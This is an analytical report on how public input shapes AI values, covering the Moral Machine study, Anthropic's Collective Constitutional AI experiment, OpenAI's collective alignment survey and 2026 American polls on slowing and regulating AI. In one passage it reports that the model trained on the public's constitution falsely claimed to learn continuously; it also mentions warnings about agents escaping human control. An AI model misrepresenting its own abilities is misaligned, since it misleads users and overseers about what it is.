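The public and the people who build AI rank ethical values somewhat differently, so it matters who chooses the values a system follows. The largest attempt to ask the public was the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers launched in June 2016. It showed players a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and they chose which of two groups it would kill by making it stay on course or swerve.

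*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions made by players of a game in 233 countries and territories. The game varied nine features, including how many people were in each group, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because several features changed at once, the researchers could estimate how much each mattered when weighed against the others. The gap for age was 49 percentage points, which means players spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

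The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French ties). The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Players in countries with more economic inequality also showed a stronger preference for people of high status.

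### What the game could not measure

The players were volunteers who had come across a popular website, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat their choices as decisive. The dilemmas were also artificial, because the car always had information that no real car has about who everyone was and exactly who would die.

A more damaging objection is that players had to favour somebody. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly gave 2,352 Americans and Britons one of two versions of the same questions. Among those who had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women. Among those who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

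Awad and colleagues point out in their reply that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less favorable wording in a second experiment, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. However, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common answer on age still favoured the young, but on sex, fitness and social status it was equal treatment. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where players left it.

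Both methods therefore suggest that people don't want cars to take sex or status into account, but the evidence on age is conflicting. A manufacturer that followed the game alone would have built a car that favoured executives over homeless people, which most players rejected once they could say so. The word "equally" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a car ignores who people are and saves the larger group, or that it picks a group at random. Paulo and Bigman argue this in a later paper and propose the term "impartiality" instead.

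Public opinion might not settle the matter even if researchers could measure it perfectly. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out any distinction between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues accept that a government may keep such a rule, but think it should be ready to justify it when a car kills a child. Furey and Hill (2020) go further and object to the game itself in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*.

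### Writing a constitution with 1,000 Americans

The Moral Machine's players had no influence over any actual car. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment that trained a language model on principles the public had chosen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that holds public consultations on technology.

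It built on Constitutional AI, a training method for which Anthropic writes a list of principles, or "constitution". In the method's main stage, a model writes two answers to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes similar answers more likely. One of Anthropic's principles was "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." Because the principles are in plain English, people who know nothing about machine learning can suggest others.

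A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which its tools did not track. Participants had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The organisers added this filter because trial runs without it produced a lot of spam. They thought it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than the filter's.

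Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

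### How the consensus score works

To find groups of people who vote alike, Polis uses their votes to place them on a two-dimensional map and then looks for clusters, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). In the study by Huang and colleagues, it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to 1,094, which is more than the study's 1,002 participants, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

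They then gave each statement a score that rewards agreement across groups, following a definition by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) in *Polis*. The score is the estimated probability that a member of the first group agrees, multiplied by the same probability for each of the other groups. Polis normally estimates each probability like this:

(agree + 1)/(votes + 2)

The added numbers stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. If three people in a group vote and all agree, the estimate is 4/5 instead of 1.

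Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 people votes on two statements. Ninety people in the first group and 30 in the second agree with statement A, while 60 in each group agree with statement B. Both statements therefore get 60% support overall.

A: (91/102) × (31/102) ≈ 0.27

B: (61/102) × (61/102) ≈ 0.36

A simple count would rank them equally, but the consensus score puts B ahead because neither group rejects it. Huang and colleagues give the product but don't say how they estimated each probability. That makes no difference in this example, because the scores are still 0.27 and 0.36 without the added numbers.

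Neither statement would have got into the constitution. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the organisers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees, or if 72% of one group and everyone in the other agree.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the project as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. This objection is only partly fair, because each group's agreement counted equally, though one group was almost twice as large as the other, and either could block a statement. One statement asked AI to put the common good above individual rights, and another asked it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of agreement across groups.

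But the score protects only the groups that Polis identifies. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of each group, and everyone outside the minority supports a statement that everyone in it opposes. The statement then scores about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and qualifies easily. Disabled people, for example, could be in this position if they vote like other participants on most statements. They did well in this consultation because other participants supported them, which the score did not guarantee.

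Chance also affected which statements were selected. If participants spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement got about 139 votes, only 49 of them from the smaller group. With 49 votes, a figure of 85% has a margin of error of about ±10 points. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so a repeat of the consultation would probably have selected some different statements.

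Huang and colleagues take the high level of agreement as a sign of common ground between people with different politics, but some of it may come from the format. Asking people whether they agree that "The AI should be fair" encourages agreement bias, and those who agree may mean quite different things by "fair". Participants also never had to choose between principles, whereas the Moral Machine made players choose every time.

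### The public's rules and the company's

The organisers merged similar statements, which left 75 principles. They estimated that the public's constitution and the company's shared about half of their concepts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on balanced and objective information, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what an AI should do, while the company's tended to describe what an AI should avoid.

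Participants voted on one another's statements and the 21 supplied ones, not on Anthropic's full list of principles, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that the public rejected half of those principles. Many people might agree with "AI should not give the impression of medical expertise", even though few would think of writing it.

Four of the company's 58 principles were meant to stop the model from offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The organisers' starting list included respect for non-Western perspectives, but the public's constitution had no principle specifically about it. Fifteen of the company's principles dealt with dangers from AI itself, such as a desire for power or self-preservation, though several of these repeated the same idea. The public's constitution had only a few such principles, including one against responses that threaten humanity and another against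 responses that seek to control people.

Requiring broad agreement also favours principles that hardly anyone could oppose. The public's constitution included instructions to choose the response "that has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". These leave the model to decide what is good.

### What the training changed

The organisers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

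| Test | Public's constitution | Company's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores. The company's model leads by 22 points on harmlessness, which means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters slightly preferred it. The text and the table in Huang and colleagues' paper differ on whether this row measures harmlessness or harmfulness, but a higher score is better according to the text.

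The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that counts how often a model falls back on stereotypes when a question can't be answered from the information supplied. The improvement was particularly large for disability. These results fit the public's principles on accessibility and impartiality. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not see how much such scores vary between training runs.

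In a comparison with opinion polls, the model trained on the public's principles surprisingly gave answers 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, as principles about impartiality would encourage. People who hold a political view evidently don't necessarily want a chatbot to share it.

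Other principles had effects that participants probably did not intend. The public's model refused to write a very scary story, which fits a principle favouring the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it claimed to learn and improve continuously, although the same constitution demanded honesty. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often such responses occurred. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model gave the evidence that it was real, while the company's model declined to take a view.

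Nobody directly measured whether either model followed its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated whether such models follow any particular principle. The experiment shows that changing the principles changed the model, but it does not show that the model did what the public wanted.

Both models were for research, and Anthropic did not replace its commercial constitution with the public's. It did add one of the public's ideas, a principle about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in March 2024.

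### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI publishes a rulebook, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company reports asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples of model behaviour. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Participants ranked answers to prompts rather than voting on principles. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. This avoids some of the vagueness of Anthropic's experiment, because a person who ranks four answers to a political question has to decide what "balanced" means for that question.

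To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, it should be compared with the 50% agreement that random rankings would produce. OpenAI warns that the model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than the Spec.

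The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce these disagreements. It used a reasoning model to propose some changes and test whether they brought the model's rankings closer to people's. A researcher who read the answers proposed others, and noticed participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

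OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposals for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the result as an update to the guidelines on political content. The consultation changed the company's published rules, which Anthropic's experiment had not immediately done. But OpenAI did not show participants the final wording, and its report includes no test of whether a model trained on the new rules behaved more as participants wanted.

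### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since run the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys not tied to any one company's model. The surveys take place every other month and use AI to explore the reasons for people's answers. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers the first seven rounds, which included more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

The surveys cover much more than how chatbots should behave. The sixth round, described in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, was about AI agents that book travel or move money on a person's behalf. In the eighth, *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how society should share the wealth that AI creates. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five people found it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI. According to *A global snapshot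 of trust and AI*, respondents trusted only public research institutions and family doctors more than their chatbots.

The project calls its sample representative of the world. The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that one round had 1,000 respondents from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country on average. Even with random sampling, the margin of error for a country with 14 respondents would be about ±26 points, so the surveys can describe a worldwide average but are too small to compare most countries.

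The Global Dialogues have less direct influence on models than the other two consultations, because the project has no chatbot of its own to retrain. It has set up Weval, which lets members of the public help design tests of AI models. Developers may change a model that does badly on these tests, but they are not required to.

### How much the public decides

All these consultations leave out many people whom AI affects. Anthropic's experiment excluded anyone without a recent interest in generative AI, and OpenAI's excluded people who could not read English. Yet a chatbot can defame someone who has never used one. Defenders can reply that the values are usually chosen by a few employees of one company, who are far less typical of the public than 1,000 volunteers. Huang and colleagues also say other communities could repeat their method, with more explanation for people who know little about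 AI.

The companies also decide what to ask. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, while OpenAI's judged prompts and answers that the company had selected. But neither group could vote on whether the company should release a model, how fast it should work or what it should do with its profits. Huang and colleagues worry that their method could distract from public input into such decisions. The Global Dialogues include broader questions, but no company has to act on the answers.

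Even on questions they chose themselves, the companies kept the final say. Anthropic told participants on its website that it would use their rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". It did so in a research model, but people who read that may well have expected more. OpenAI openly says that the more authority a rule has in the Spec, the less likely the company is to change it because of public input. Yet it expects a lot from an advisory survey when it lists collective alignment, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, among the ways to "help keep humanity in control" of AI.

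A company has good reasons to keep a veto. OpenAI's participants ranked the answers to each prompt without having to weigh one principle against another, so they could favour an erotic answer without considering children's safety, or a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign sent out a million of them. The company is also responsible for the harm its product does, even if a survey supported the behaviour that caused it.

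Huang and colleagues defend public input with an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He thinks that people who disagree about morality need principles for AI that are widely seen as fair, and don't need to find the one true moral theory. A fair procedure can produce such principles even if some participants dislike the result. On this view, 1,000 people with equal votes have a better claim to choose an AI's values than its developers do, even if the developers know more.

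The argument is much weaker when the developers can discard the result, since a procedure is hardly fair if one side can overrule it in private. Publication helps somewhat because it lets outsiders check what the companies ignored. Anthropic released the votes and both constitutions, and OpenAI released its participants' answers. A company could go further and still keep its veto by announcing beforehand how much agreement a proposal needs, then publishing its reason whenever it rejects a proposal that reaches that level.

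## Polls on slowing and regulating AI: wording and sponsors

Pollsters have often asked Americans how fast companies should develop AI, and did so again in September and October 2026, after a series of warnings about AI agents (systems that act on their own) escaping human control. Far more people wanted to slow development than to speed it up. But the share who would "stop" or "pause" AI ranges from very few to almost two thirds, and much of that range seems to come from the questions' wording and the answers offered.

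### Five polls from the autumn of 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of American adults were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This wording is easy to agree with, since even someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can be somewhat concerned that it could potentially happen. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. About a third of Americans therefore seem to regard extinction as a serious danger, and roughly another third seem to worry about it but don't consider it that serious.

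Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous agents harming it. These answers are consistent with the 73%, because someone can worry about both, and human misuse of AI could also threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports, from separate questions, that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others.

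The warnings about agents don't seem to have changed people's overall judgement much. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March the figure was 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The poll then offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

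The Associated Press and NORC asked about the present pace instead. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

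CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. They found that people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

CNN's poll, released on 24 September, asked about feelings toward AI and about regulation. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that three quarters of Americans felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about the rapid growth of AI. Nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence. The second figure is about a hypothetical future, so it isn't the share of Americans who are worried about AI today.

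### How the answer options change the result

Several earlier polls asked about pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June. In early 2026, Fox News asked registered voters whether the use of AI was moving too quickly (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). In December 2025, it had asked voters to choose between a careful approach and a rapid one (*Voters say go slow on AI development*).

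| Poll | Respondents | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Adults, probability panel | Too quickly / about right / too slowly / not sure | 63% / 19% / 2% / 16% |
| Fox News, early 2026 | Registered voters | Too quickly / right pace / too slowly | About 60% / 30% / 6% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | Adults, opt-in panel | Too quickly / about right / too slowly | 65% / 22% / 1% |
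| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults | Too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated / slow down / two other options | 30% / 47% / 23%, including no opinion |
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults, opt-in panel | Included slowing down and stopping completely | Slow down; very few for stopping |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful, to manage risks / rapid, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% / 20% |

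The first four questions are the most alike, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast stayed between 60% and 65%. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. The AP-NORC results add up to 99%, so hardly anyone can have declined to choose. Its figures were higher than Pew's by 8 points for "about right", 6 points for "too slow" and only 1 point for "too fast". If opinion did not change between February and October, nearly all of the unsure people would have picked "about right" or "too slow" if they had been pressed to choose. Leaving out "not sure" evidently does little to inflate the "too fast" majority.

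Small differences between these polls mean little. A few weeks before YouGov's 65%, another of its polls for *The Economist* found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). If each poll had about 1,500 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of three or four points. A slight change in wording or a real change in opinion could account for the rest.

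Support for stopping AI depends much more on the question. Quinnipiac's 30% chose a temporary stop on powerful systems only, until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News reports on people who wanted to stop AI "completely", which would presumably include software that helps doctors read scans. Someone who supports the temporary stop may well oppose the complete one.

Offering a middle option also makes a large difference. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 9% said that AI does more good than harm, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's September poll. Gallup asked about society and let people say that the good and harm were equal, which 52% did, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life and reported no such option. The share who said "more harm" differed less, at 39% in Gallup's survey and 53% in Quinnipiac's. Quoting only Gallup's 9% would suggest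 that almost nobody likes AI, though many of the people who chose the middle option probably have a mildly favourable view.

CNN found three quarters of Americans more fearful than hopeful about AI, while Pew found 52% more concerned than excited in June. The answer options may explain the gap. CNN's question apparently left out Pew's "equally" option, so people had to choose a side.

In every version of the pace question, far more people supported going slower than going faster. The lead was narrowest in Fox's December poll, where respondents favored caution by about four to one. That poll had no middle option and gave a patriotic reason for the rapid approach. But polls show that most Americans want to halt AI only when the question is worded in particular ways.

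### Party differences

Republicans were less eager than Democrats for regulation, but most of them still thought there was too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, nearly all of them the same people. Its August 2026 topline report includes both sets of results. CNN asked whether the federal government had done enough.

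| Government has done too little | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| CNN, September | 85% | 67% | 63% |

The gap between the parties was 22 to 24 points in all three surveys. The rise among Republicans between Annenberg's two surveys could be due to chance, and CNN worded its question differently, so the table is weak evidence that Republicans are moving towards regulation.

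The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), the first release on the spring survey, reports that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little. The August report gives 61% for the same survey, possibly because it counts people who named no party as independents. The group had only 162 people, so reclassifying a few dozen could change the result this much.

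Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than President Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. Annenberg describes this as relatively little polarisation because the gap was wider on the other issues, but a 65-point gap is still large. People from both parties may want more regulation and still disagree about whom they trust to write it.

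AP-NORC found a wide party gap on pace as well. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In YouGov's poll around the start of June, the figures were 71% and 66%. One possible reason for the difference between the polls is that Trump has since spoken out against slowing down, and some Republicans have followed him. But the gap on regulation was the same in CNN's September poll as in Annenberg's summer survey, so no effect of Trump's opposition is visible there. The difference on pace could also come from the samples, since YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, according to its notes on method.

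### Whether young people are more worried

Three polls from 2026 found younger adults more negative about AI than older adults. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60. In the ABC News poll, 65% of adults under 30 said that AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. Annenberg's summer survey found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over.

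By contrast, YouGov found in February that younger adults trusted AI more than older adults did and were more likely to expect it to help the economy. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

The sample is one likely cause. Annenberg, which uses a probability panel, asked about the economy only days after YouGov did. In its poll, 45% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect over the next ten years, compared with 29% of those 65 or over. The younger group was no more likely to expect a positive effect. Annenberg's result deserves more trust because opt-in samples are especially inaccurate for people under 30.

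Fox News picks registered voters at random from a national voter file, so opt-in sampling can't explain its results. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) reports that in a May poll, 69% of voters under 30 thought it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those aged 65 or over. Asked what regulation should prioritize, 66% of the younger group and 88% of the older group chose protecting the public over promoting innovation.

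These questions were about what the government should do, and young people may consider AI harmful without expecting much help from regulators. In Fox's December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful approach, and the share of under-30s who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years. Yet they leaned towards oversight by the technology industry, while the oldest voters preferred Congress. Annenberg's figures weaken this explanation, since 74% of adults under 30 said that the government had done too little, compared with 70% of the oldest group.

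One remaining disagreement is about age. In early 2026, Fox found that voters aged 65 or over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found the reverse in a poll of all adults. Young people who register to vote may differ from those who don't, and a Fox poll of about 1,000 voters includes few people under 30. Young people's views were also changing quickly in the months between the two polls.

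### Whether attitudes improved before 2026

Gallup reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, while Pew's figures for concern hardly moved over the same period. Splitting the results by age removes much of the conflict. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so the figure for those aged 30 or over can be calculated from the overall and under-30 figures. For Gallup in 2023 it is (40 − 0.2 × 30)/0.8, or about 43%.

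| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, more harm than good: all adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Under 30 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| 30 and over (calculated) | 43% | 30% | 37% |
| Pew, more concerned than excited: all adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Under 30 | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30 and over (calculated) | 55% | 51% | 51% |

Young people became more negative in both series, by 17 points in Gallup's and 13 in Pew's. Only older people's attitudes improved between 2023 and 2025. Based on these approximate calculations, the remaining disagreement between the two series is about people aged 30 and over, whose views changed a lot in Gallup's surveys but only slightly in Pew's.

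The questions could produce that difference. Suppose a 50-year-old thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good, decided in 2025 that the two were equal, and changed her mind again in 2026. If she was more concerned than excited the whole time, Pew's figures would not show these changes. Pew's question also can't measure whether someone who was already worried has become more worried.

Other polls support Gallup's finding that views of AI have recently become less favorable. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share answering "more harm than good" rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. There is less support for the improvement Gallup found before that. In December 2025, 63% of voters polled by Fox were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Gallup's and Fox's findings could both be correct if worry fell for a while and then rose sharply in late 2025,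 but Fox's figures cover only two dates, too few to tell whether that happened.

### Polls by organisations with a stake

Campaign groups and industry bodies pay for polls to show lawmakers that the public agrees with them. A sponsor can get a helpful result through wording, without falsifying anything. If a bill would make AI companies test their most powerful models and let the state sue them for disasters, a supporter might ask, "Should AI companies have to test their products for catastrophic risks?" An opponent might ask, "Should the state impose new rules that could drive start-ups and jobs elsewhere?" A majority of the same people could answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

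The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution in deploying AI, commissioned its first poll from YouGov in July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of 1,001 voters preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. About three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

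Two months earlier, Quinnipiac had found that only 54% thought AI would threaten humanity, while 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). When Quinnipiac asked in 2026 about a threat that "could potentially" arise, the figure was 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) states that the university pays for all its polls. The word "could" probably does more than the institute's agenda to explain its higher figure, although three years of news separate Quinnipiac's two figures.

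The institute's poll wasn't extreme on general mood either. It found that 62% were mostly or somewhat concerned and 21% were excited, a ratio of about three to one. In Pew's survey a few weeks later, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered the opposite group by about five to one.

Demand Progress (2025), an American campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". This is a leading question, because it suggests the answer and gives vivid reasons for it. Even so, only 63% said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure. When asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. That is less support than Quinnipiac University found for safety standards, partly because of the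 unsure respondents. Among people who took a side, support was 86% in the Demand Progress poll and 91% in the Quinnipiac poll.

Some polls by companies that are not campaigning on AI also use loaded wording. In May 2025, a poll of 2,123 adults by Axios and the research firm Harris found that 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". People who would otherwise favour speed might still want companies to get AI right. AURN News reported this result under the headline *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), but whether AI is now advancing too quickly is a different question.

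### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published a poll on "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI in October 2025. In the poll, just under two thirds of American adults supported "an immediate pause on development until safety is proven", and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

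These shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both a pause and slow development. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose one option, and only 30% picked stopping, while 47% picked slowing down. Many people who would accept a pause seem to prefer a slowdown when both are offered.

The condition for ending the pause also matters. The institute's version would last until somebody had proved AI safe, which might take decades or never happen, while Quinnipiac's would last until somebody could evaluate its safety, which could be much sooner. Respondents who read "until safety is proven" may have imagined something like the tests a new drug has to pass, and the institute's poll doesn't show how many would still support a pause with no foreseeable end.

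The institute's poll is better evidence on other points. Adults most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine how such AI develops, with technology companies fourth. Most people also expected superhuman AI to arrive, even though they wanted safeguards. Someone who wants a pause but thinks development is inevitable may be expressing disapproval more than predicting or demanding a particular law.

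Before trusting a figure from a poll like this, a reader should find the full question and all the answer options. It matters whether people could say they were unsure or choose a middle option, and whether the question mentioned a downside, such as slower medical progress or falling behind China. The reader should also check who paid for the poll, how the pollster recruited respondents, and whether the sponsor published every question or only those that supported its position. The figure is weak evidence if no independent pollster has found something similar.

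### Real preferences or passing impressions

One argument for taking these majorities seriously is that they vary little. In four surveys by different pollsters, with different samples and slightly different wording, between 60% and 65% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. If respondents were guessing, about as many should have said "too slow" as "too fast". Support for caution also holds when the question includes a trade-off. Quinnipiac's respondents backed safety standards even if they slowed AI down, and 80% of voters in Fox's May poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

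Annenberg's repeated interviews provide another check on whether people have real opinions, since those who don't should give a different answer each time. The correlation between people's answers in spring and summer about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation for how often people said they used AI was 0.66, so opinions about AI's impact were about as stable as people's reports of their own behaviour. The 0.64 figure covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people who took part both times, apparently because the others were unsure at least once, and Annenberg gives no such figure for views on regulation.

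Sceptics can reply that people may hold a stable attitude to something they barely understand. In a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%, about the same as tossing a coin. Daily users scored 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. The sample was opt-in, and careless respondents would lower the scores.

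Some of the preferences are also hard to satisfy together. Most of CBS News's respondents wanted American companies to slow down and to develop AI faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down as well. Fox's May poll found respondents split on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation (51%) or act alone (49%).

People agree even less on who should regulate AI. In Fox's December poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A few months later, Annenberg offered only the federal and state governments as options; 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure. When Fox let voters rate each body separately in May, 51% assigned a great deal of responsibility to the federal government and 54% to the industry. A politician could cite different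 results from these polls to justify either federal law or self-regulation.

Americans therefore do seem to want more caution, though their support for any particular law or institution seems much less settled. People who know little about AI can still reasonably want caution, just as a patient who can't explain how a drug works can reasonably want it tested. But a lawmaker who cites a poll in support of a bill should expect that support to change once opponents describe the bill in their own words.

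Some researchers try to imitate that debate within the survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) tells respondents about AI's benefits and about concerns over it, such as criminals using AI to take down energy grids, before asking for their views. This gives people more information than a single sentence does, but, like the definition of a "global risk" in the 2018 survey, it could also make them think of catastrophe before they answer. Researchers could measure that effect by giving the briefing to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

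## From opinion to votes and laws: the 2026 American midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, along with many governors and state legislators. Polls of people who voted seem to conflict on whether AI mattered to them. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Data centers house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models, among other things. A week later, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the figure but gives neither the question's wording nor the sample size.

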